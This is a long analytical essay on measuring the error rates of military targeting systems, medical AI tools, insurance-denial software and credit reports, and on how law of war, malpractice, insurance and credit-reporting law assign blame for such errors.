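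Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly cut civilian-protection staff, who look for civilians near targets, by more than 90% at the military's regional and specialist commands and took specialists off the teams that develop targets, according to an April letter from senators published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026). Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, told the Senate that the other nine still worked on civilian protection in other posts. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A full team might have caught the wrong entry, but it had also gone uncorrected in the years before the cuts.

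Most official explanations were about intent. Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would not deliberately target a school, and the Republican senator John Kennedy called the strike a mistake. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July, he allowed that old intelligence or an American mistake might be the cause, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. Cooper also defended the choice of location, saying in May that the school stood on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). (The IRGC is the Revolutionary Guard.)

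None of them gave an expected error rate for American targeting. Cooper came closest when he told the senators about "the one incident that we've had after more than 13,000 strikes". One in 13,000 is about 0.008%, but he was counting only the incident under investigation. Senators had listed four incidents in which US forces had or might have harmed civilians, and The New York Times had reported strikes on 22 schools, though Cooper said the military could not corroborate those strikes. The number of strikes also doesn't show how reliable the target list was. To measure its reliability, someone would have to check a sample of its entries and count how many were out of date.

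Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) rejects the official explanation but does not claim that anyone meant to kill children. Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly had not done so. She called for public findings, reforms, and discipline or prosecution of those responsible.

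The findings have been slow to appear. In April, a general from outside Central Command gave the command an initial report. In early July, the Pentagon had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented. A US official told him that the independent inquiry had replaced the review and needed more time because the failures went back years. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

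Central Command does not appear to have announced any changes to its procedures, but Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of an earlier fault, partly because doing so would discourage repairs.

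### From mistake to war crime

Lawyers assess a strike like this in stages, starting with the target, and an army can be in breach at one stage without anyone being guilty of a crime at the next. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The school's past as part of a base therefore could not justify the attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Orenstein considers the strike a violation on its face, though he notes that US doctrine accepts an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful.

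Those who plan an attack must also take precautions. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must take constant care to spare civilians. Feasibility depends on the time, information and resources available, so the duty resembles reasonable care in negligence law. A soldier under fire may have seconds to decide, but the government had spent weeks planning the campaign that included the Minab strike. The target there was a stationary building, and commercial satellite images showed what it had become. Orenstein finds these facts hard to reconcile with the duty. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual is more lenient, because under it poor military judgement is not by itself a breach.

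A state that fails to take feasible precautions owes reparations, but that failure is not necessarily a war crime. A war crime requires a serious violation committed with criminal intent. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) argues that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, can be enough. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. But she acknowledges that experts disagree, and that the US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. Orenstein reaches a different result under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and on the facts known in March, he thought a stale database entry fell well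 short of that standard.

Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it removes the mental state that the crime requires. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a naval building does not intend to attack a school, even if he was careless to believe it. But if recklessness is enough for the crime, the same belief does not protect an officer who knew there was a serious risk that it was wrong. Officials who say they would never deliberately hit a school are denying intent, but they do not address whether they were reckless or failed to take precautions.

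The warnings that Cohen described in July matter for the same reason. Orenstein had written that commanders were unlikely to be liable for war crimes unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. Commanders had reportedly been warned that the data were old, but there is no public evidence that anyone told them the building was a school. The warnings therefore help show that they knew of a risk, but not how serious they thought it was. Orenstein's preferred charge, dereliction of duty under US military law, would avoid much of this problem because it covers negligence. However, it applies only to people in uniform, so Hegseth could not be charged with it.

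The UN's position on the Minab school strike is less clear than Erfan's statement that the UN considers it likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime. In March, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran expressed deep shock at the strike and said that the wider American and Israeli attacks violated the UN Charter, according to TimesLIVE (2026). The mission's war-crime finding that month was about a different attack, on Evin prison in Tehran. A separate group of UN experts said that the school strike raised "the most serious concerns under international law" and called for an independent investigation. In April, more than 100 US-based experts in international law said that the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

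### Does a measured error rate prove recklessness?

An army that has measured its errors, the argument goes, can no longer call them mistakes. Lavender is a better test of this than the Minab strike, because no error rate was published for the database entry that led to that strike. Suppose an officer approves 50 names, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one name is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. An officer who knew the rate and approved dozens of names a day could be almost certain of approving a wrong one within a day or two.

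That might satisfy even a strict test of intent. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a consequence if he knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". But prosecutors normally have to prove a crime in a particular attack, and the officer could say of each attack that the target was 90% likely to be the right man. Tribe's problem arises here too, with the officer as the defendant. No international court seems to have ruled on whether near-certainty about a series of attacks can count as intent in any one of them.

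The argument could also be used to condemn every army, since human analysts make mistakes at some rate too, whether or not anyone measures it. If knowing the error rate were enough to make a commander reckless, he could protect himself by never asking for it, and an army that tested its software would be in a worse legal position than one that did not.

Recklessness requires a risk that is unjustified as well as known, and the lack of justification is a better basis for the argument. The army knew of the risk because it had measured the error rate. Whether the risk was justified depends on the value of the target, the urgency of the attack and the checks the army could have made. If the officers' account is accurate, the inadequate checks are a strong argument against Lavender's use, because checking only a target's sex would miss most possible errors. An army would have a much better defence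 if analysts had examined each name properly and still missed a few errors.

The protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which bears on the 10%. It does not specify how much doubt is enough, and governments disagree. If a one-in-ten chance is enough, then attacking anyone solely because Lavender marked them would be unlawful, whatever the army's average performance. Fixed limits on civilian deaths raise a similar difficulty. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that an army can't set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike will be proportionate.

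As Kumar summarises *Mistakes in War* (2024), Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan argue more broadly that supposed mistakes in war often result from systemic failures that the military could have identified and predicted, and that international law may treat some of them as war crimes. Khan, reporting for The New York Times, had earlier obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's internal assessments of reported civilian casualties. A recurring failure can put an army on notice even if no one has measured its rate. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an outdated map, so the danger of old target data was known long before Minab.

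It is difficult to prove what one person knew from what an institution should have known. The 2019 analyst, the staff who maintained the database, the officers who drew up the coordinates and the commanders who approved them each had part of the information. A court could find that the United States had failed to take precautions without being able to convict any individual of a war crime. Hathaway and Khan's argument is therefore more persuasive about state responsibility than about personal guilt, unless an investigation finds a commander who understood the problem and went ahead.

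### Machines compared with soldiers

Some defenders of military AI accept that machines will kill the wrong people and ask whether human soldiers would do better. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, makes this argument in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He says critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. Real soldiers, he argues, are frightened, tired, angry and biased, so a weapon that makes mistakes might still comply with the law of war more often than they do. Lavender and Maven are not autonomous weapons, because people approve the targets, but the officer who trusted statistics more than a grieving colleague made much the same point.

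Whether AI or people identify targets more accurately depends on the task and the date. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Image recognition has improved greatly since then. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where the difficulty was knowing what people used a building for rather than recognising it as a building. A program that compared every target with current maps might well have done better there than the people did.

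A more accurate system can still cause more deaths if it makes attacks easier. An army that carries out 1,000 strikes and picks the wrong target in 2% of them makes 20 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes, the army makes 30. Albergotti, who compares military AI with self-driving cars that crash less often than people do, concedes that automation could also produce deadly errors on a large scale.

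Marta Bo, who works on international criminal law, is more concerned with the people who decide to use such systems. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, she examined the problem that, if a war crime requires direct intent, someone could deploy a weapon knowing that it might attack civilians and escape liability because he did not want it to. In 2024, she and Jessica Dorsey warned that AI can speed up targeting until people have too little time for the judgement that precautions require. Heller's comparison does not remove either problem. Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, a commander might still be at fault for giving his staff only 20 seconds to find them.

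## How are wrong diagnoses and denials counted when medicine uses AI?

Medical researchers have published the error rates of tests for decades. No test separates the sick from the well perfectly, so whoever sets a test's threshold has to choose between missing more disease and raising more false alarms. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network, studied nearly 1.7 million screening mammograms taken between 2007 and 2013. For every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists called back 116 women for further tests. About five of those women had cancer, and the radiologists missed roughly one other case.

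That is a false discovery rate of about 96%, higher than the 91% in the invented benefits program. Doctors accept it because a recall leads to another scan, and nobody starts chemotherapy based on the first scan alone. The benefits agency, by contrast, stopped the cleaner's payments without a second check.

Missed cancers take longer to count than false alarms because researchers have to follow the women who were told they were well. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which AI helped the radiologists, then counted the cancers discovered between that screening and the next. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The false positive rates were 1.5% and 1.4%. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance, but the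 trial showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

### What the regulator asks of a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges many diagnostic programs on sensitivity and specificity. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Its trial plan required a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Among 819 patients with usable results, the program found 173 of the 198 who had the disease (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (a specificity of 89.5%). It passed although it missed 25 people with the disease. Many people with diabetes never have an eye examination, so a test that misses one case in eight can still find a lot of disease.

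About a quarter of the patients in the trial had the disease, and 73% of the program's positive results were right. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have it, about 30% of positive results would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. A doctor who knows only that the program passed can't tell how far to trust a positive result.

The FDA has no single pass mark for AI. Aidoc, which sells software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, has used a goal of 80% for both measures. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, counts at least 1,357 authorised devices that use AI. Most of these devices did not need trials on patients, because a maker can satisfy the FDA by comparing its product with an earlier device, even one without AI. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI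 specialists in a key unit left after government cuts in 2025. A health department spokesman said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device.

### What a malpractice court asks

The software's average sensitivity does little to help a patient whose disease it missed. To win a malpractice case, she usually has to show that her clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused her injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the circumstances, and other doctors testify about what that was. Whether a radiologist was negligent in missing a tumour therefore depends more on how easy it was to see than on the radiologist's overall record.

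Most courts let the medical profession set this standard, but Washington State's Supreme Court refused to in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors discovered when she was 32. They had not tested her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test people under 40, about one in 25,000 of whom had glaucoma. The court held that the doctors were negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and would have protected her. It relied partly on *The T.J. Hooper*, the case of the tugs without radios.

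The ruling has a statistical weakness. If a pressure test wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, testing 25,000 patients produces about 500 false alarms for one real case, and the follow-up tests cost money and can cause harm. Few courts elsewhere have followed the ruling, and critics link such rulings to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### The Epic sepsis model

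Hospitals can't rely on a developer's error rate, because a program may do worse on their own patients. The best-known example is a warning system for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The system recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic medical records, provided it to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

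Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

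| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded every time the score was high, they would have had to make 109 checks to find each case that developed within the next four hours. The false omission rate, the share of unflagged patients who had sepsis, was only 5%, mostly because sepsis was uncommon.

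Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, which covers every threshold.

The figures also differed because each side counted different things. Epic's definition of sepsis depended partly on billing codes, and the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as a clue, so a prediction could count as correct even if a doctor already suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues found only 183 cases in which the model flagged a patient whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. In a later Michigan analysis (*NEJM AI*, 2024), the model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used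 only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

An inaccurate model may still help if people respond to it well. In a randomised trial at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland, staff saw the Epic alerts for some emergency patients and not for others. When staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. Unlike the Michigan studies, which measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, this trial measured what happened to patients.

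Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore apply to an old version and don't measure the accuracy of the one Epic sells now. In 2024 the FDA authorised a competing AI test for sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, so hospitals now have an option that a regulator has examined.

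### A hundred reports and no number of operations

Once a device is in use, the FDA learns of problems mainly through reports from makers, hospitals and others. Reuters used these reports to investigate the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the system, including one of an injury, in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021. Afterwards it received at least 100, which described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these injury cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for an instrument. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

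That is about nine times as many reports a year, but calculating an injury rate requires knowing how many operations surgeons performed with the system. A hundred reports from 10,000 operations would be one in 100, and from 200,000 operations it would be one in 2,000. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports did not rise. Judging whether the AI made surgery riskier would also require the injury rate for similar operations without it, because sinus surgery has always carried some risk of damaging an artery.

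The number of reports is unreliable too. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several may concern one incident, and that they cannot establish blame by themselves. Many problems also go unreported. In 16 other reports, Medtronic heart monitors had allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. By this account, most of the 16 were not errors by the AI, but outsiders can't check that because Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each.

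Integra LifeSciences, which bought the TruDi business in 2024, told Reuters that the reports showed only that surgeons had been using the system during operations that went wrong. It said no credible evidence showed that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Samsung Medison, responding to a report alleging that its software had mislabelled body parts in fetal ultrasound images, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Both companies disputed that the reports showed errors by their products, and neither gave an error rate.

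Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Donna Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent, which then sold TruDi, set "only 80% accuracy" as a goal for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it merely distributed the product. Reuters could not verify them because the supporting material is under a court order. Even if the figure is right, a court would need to know what it measured. It could describe a program that places an instrument within a millimetre 80% of the time and within two millimetres the rest, or one that is badly wrong in one operation out of five.

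Recalls allow a somewhat better comparison than reports do. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters, and 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. Reports can still alert regulators to a possible problem, and two damaged arteries are reason enough to inspect the product, whatever the rate.

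### The 90% error rate

The most quoted error rate in American medical AI comes from a lawsuit over insurance. Medicare is the federal health programme for older people, and more than half of those eligible get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in that market, owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of six million other patients.

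According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell and broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing home for 19 days in July 2022, then stopped, saying that further days were not medically necessary. His family appealed repeatedly and lost. They paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate" and that UnitedHealth knew this. The figure refers to reversed denials, not to a test of the program's forecasts. The plaintiffs say that over 90% of denials are reversed by the insurer on appeal or by a federal administrative judge. They make this claim "upon information and belief", a lawyers' phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Although he is a critic of the insurers, Potter (2026) confirms in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that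 the figure covers only denials that patients challenged.

The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong.

Another problem with the 0.2% is that the complaint takes it from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. The health research organisation KFF gives figures for Medicare Advantage itself in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part.

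| Per 100,000 denials | Complaint's figures | KFF's figures for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 11,500 |
| Reversed | 180 | about 9,280 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 88,500 |
| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 9.3% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 97.8% |

The bottom two rows are based on the assumption that every appeal was decided correctly. The KFF figures cover all kinds of care from all Medicare Advantage insurers, so they do not measure nH Predict either. They do show that appeals are far more common in this market than the complaint suggests.

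The reversal rate isn't a reliable estimate of how many unchallenged denials were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which would make the estimate too high. But some very sick patients with strong cases can't manage an appeal. KFF points out that an insurer may also reverse a denial because a doctor has since supplied a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the documents available.

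A failed appeal is also unreliable evidence that a denial was correct. An outside reviewer rejected the appeal of Carol Clemens, another plaintiff, who according to the complaint could barely speak or eat solid food. She went home, fell, and had a serious brain bleed within a week. The measure behind the 90% figure counts both her denial and Lokken's as correct.

A random sample avoids most of these difficulties. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers re-examine a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had made in one week of June 2019. Of the denied requests, 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules, while more than eight in ten appeals succeeded that year. The sample is small and old, and it does not concern any particular program, but it suggests that the share of appeals that succeed can be much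 higher than the share of all denials that are wrong.

### UnitedHealth's answer and the court's rulings

UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The company also says that medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). In its latest formal reply, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% claim and says it appears to rest on data for the whole market. It also denies that 80% of its prior authorisation denials are reversed on appeal, but gives no figures of its own.

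The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the program's forecast and punished those who did not. UnitedHealth denies this. If the allegation is true, comparing the forecasts with how long patients stayed would be a weak test of the program's accuracy, because staff would have ended payments roughly when the program predicted.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let part of the case against UnitedHealth proceed. According to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025), he ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he kept the claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith under that contract. He also excused the plaintiffs from completing every stage of appeal before suing. He later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only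 breaches of the plan's own terms, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

Chipman and Graham (2026) note in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions. The central question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, which makes the error rate less important than the publicity implies. A patient whose stay should have ended might still have a claim if no clinician made the decision, while a patient wrongly refused by a careless doctor might not. Joanne Barrows and four others are suing the insurer Humana over the same program, and their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) says they are challenging the process and "not the denial of any individual claim".

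In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The dispute has since turned partly to whether the plaintiffs paid too much for plans that were worth less because of nH Predict, as they argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). They opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from revising prices that a regulator has accepted. On 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth add the defence and moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In mid-October, Georgetown Law's list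 of filings showed no ruling on whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Since March 2026, federal rules have required insurers to publish the percentage of prior authorization requests they deny and the percentage they approve after an appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025, compared with an average of 12% among the large insurers studied. It also reports that those insurers reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. But insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals, so the percentage does not show how many denials they reversed.

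### Who bears the failure

When AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the clinician is usually the easiest person to sue. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, point out that doctors are safest from liability if they follow standard care whatever the program recommends. If the program correctly suggests something unusual and the doctor ignores it, the patient may suffer but the doctor will probably not be liable. That encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already think rather than to catch their own mistakes. The standard may change as AI becomes routine, and researchers have begun to test how mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with the software. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding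 appropriately to its recommendations.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself if it chooses a poor system or never checks how well the system works there. After the Michigan study, a hospital that used a sepsis alert without testing it locally would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the alert's errors. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends local testing and continued monitoring. A patient's lawyer could cite this guidance as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

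The maker may be liable for a defective product, but it has several defences. As with the parking software, the maker often has to warn only the user, who here is the doctor. If the device went through the FDA's strictest form of approval, federal law blocks many claims under state law, as the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Most AI devices reach the market through an easier route, comparison with an earlier product, which gives their makers much less protection from such claims.

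State law and contracts can both change who pays. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and puts 50% of the blame on the surgeon, 20% on the hospital and 30% on the software's maker. In some states each pays only its own share, so if the maker is bankrupt, the patient loses $300,000. In others, she may be able to collect it from the surgeon or the hospital. If the hospital's purchase contract required it to cover the maker's legal losses, it would pay $500,000 instead of $200,000. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, urge hospitals to negotiate such terms before they buy, and to demand that developers accept responsibility for errors in their products. They found few court decisions about AI and relied mostly on cases about older software, so how juries will divide the blame is still largely a guess.

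Insurers, by contrast, owe the patient what the plan promises and what the law makes it cover. The agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers in February 2024 that they may use a program to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care on that prediction alone. The insurer must make sure the program follows Medicare's rules, even if another company built it. California has gone further. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary under the plans the state regulates. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate, and an insurer whose program was right 99% of the time would still need someone to look at the patient's own records.

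## How accurate must credit files and credit scores be?

In the United States, lenders usually judge people by credit files kept by three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. These companies collect details of loans, missed payments and debts from thousands of sources and sell them as credit reports. Scoring companies such as FICO turn a report into a score, a number that predicts whether the person will repay. Even if the file is an accurate record of the person's past, that prediction can be wrong. American law sets a standard of accuracy for files but no comparable one for scores.

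### One study and two announcements

The best measurement of credit file accuracy is an old study, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed in 2012. The FTC chose 1,001 people to resemble the public, and they reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with a researcher's help. They disputed possible errors through the ordinary legal process, and the FTC compared their reports and scores before and after.

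When the FTC published the results in February 2013, it led with the 5% of consumers whose errors could make them pay more for loans or insurance. It added that one in five consumers had an error that a bureau corrected, and its chief economist called the numbers "eye-opening". The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, responded the same day with a press release based on the same study, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (2013). CDIA said that 2.2% of reports had an error that would raise the price a consumer paid, and that 95% of consumers were unaffected by errors.

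| Figure | Counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | About 260 people who found a possible error that might affect their score | 1,001 people |
| 20% | About 200 people who disputed an error and had at least one report changed | 1,001 people |
| 13% | About 130 people whose score changed as a result | 1,001 people |
| 5% | About 50 people whose score changed enough that it might affect whether they got credit or on what terms | 1,001 people |
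| 2.2% | About 65 reports with an error that serious | 2,968 reports |

The 5% of people and the 2.2% of reports reflect the same serious errors. About 65 faulty reports belonged to about 50 people, so most of those people had the problem in only one of their three files. A lender that checks one report at random has a 2.2% chance of seeing a serious error. Mortgage lenders usually check all three, so the 5% is closer to their applicants' risk.

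The association's claim that 95% were unaffected is harder to defend. That 95% includes about 8% whose scores changed by a smaller amount and another 7% whose reports contained an error that did not change their score. But quoting only the 20% who had errors leaves out that about three-quarters of them would probably have been offered the same terms without the errors.

The study could not count errors that people did not notice, and a bureau's refusal to change a report did not prove that the report was right. In 2015, the FTC published a follow-up study of 121 participants whose disputes the bureaus had not fully resolved in their favour. Eighty-four still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

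Nobody appears to have repeated the study on a representative sample since. In a 2024 project by the magazine Consumer Reports, 44% of about 4,300 volunteers found an error in their reports, but people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, received roughly 3 million complaints in 2024, more than four-fifths of them about credit or other consumer reports. These complaints don't give an error rate either, because someone with the same mistake in three files can complain three times, and the bureaus say that credit-repair firms send many complaints in bulk.

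### A duty about procedures

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 sets no acceptable rate of error. It requires a bureau to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that does so is not liable for an error that occurs anyway. Courts decide what is reasonable much as they do in negligence cases.

A person can still sue over a single error. If the bureau was negligent, she can recover her losses. If it broke the law wilfully, which includes acting recklessly, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a jury may add punitive damages.

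In *Sarver v. Experian* (2004), a man lost such a case even though his report showed a bankruptcy that wasn't his and a bank had refused him credit. The federal appeals court noted that Experian processed more than 50 million updates a day from about 40,000 sources, and that checking every report for oddities would be enormously expensive. It held that one mistake, without evidence of a wider problem, did not make the procedures unreasonable, in effect accepting error-rate framing as a defence.

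Bureaus can also often blame their sources. The CDIA emphasised that 88% of the errors in the FTC study came from information that lenders and others had supplied. Courts generally let a bureau rely on a source that seems trustworthy until the consumer disputes the information. The bureau must then investigate, usually within 30 days.

### Matched to a terrorist list

TransUnion could not use that defence when it linked thousands of people to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, because the fault was in its own method. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list, and companies that do business with anyone on it risk heavy fines. In 2002, TransUnion began selling lenders an alert for applicants whose names matched a name on it.

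In *Ramirez v. TransUnion*, the federal appeals judges Murguia and McKeown (2020) describe how a contractor's software compared an applicant's first and last names with those on the list and accepted near matches, such as Cortez for Cortes. The software ignored birth dates, although TransUnion checked at least one detail besides the name for every other kind of information in its reports. It used simple matching rather than machine learning, and the reason for its errors was easy to see.

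Sandra Cortez sued in 2005, after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. TransUnion had repeatedly told her there was no alert on her report. It argued in court that the act did not cover the alerts, partly because the contractor stored the list. A jury awarded her $800,000, which the trial judge cut to $150,000. In August 2010, an appeals court upheld the verdict and said the jury could reasonably conclude that TransUnion should have done more, such as comparing birth dates.

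TransUnion then required an exact match of both names and decided to call the result a "potential match". It was still matching on names alone in February 2011, when Sergio Ramirez and his wife tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer. The salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on "a terrorist list". The report gave Ramirez's birth year as 1976 and showed that the two men he supposedly matched were born in 1951 and the 1960s. His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad. When he asked for his report, TransUnion sent him a copy without the alert, then a separate letter about the match that did not explain how to dispute it.

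The stricter matching had cut the false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If that is the share of people checked whom the software wrongly flagged, it still meant 5,000 false alerts for every million people checked. Murguia and McKeown point out that TransUnion had no data showing that any of its matches was correct. Very few people who apply for credit in America are on the list, so cutting the false positive rate tenfold could still leave the false discovery rate (the share of alerts that are wrong) at or near 100%. The Treasury had warned the company in October 2010 that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent people.

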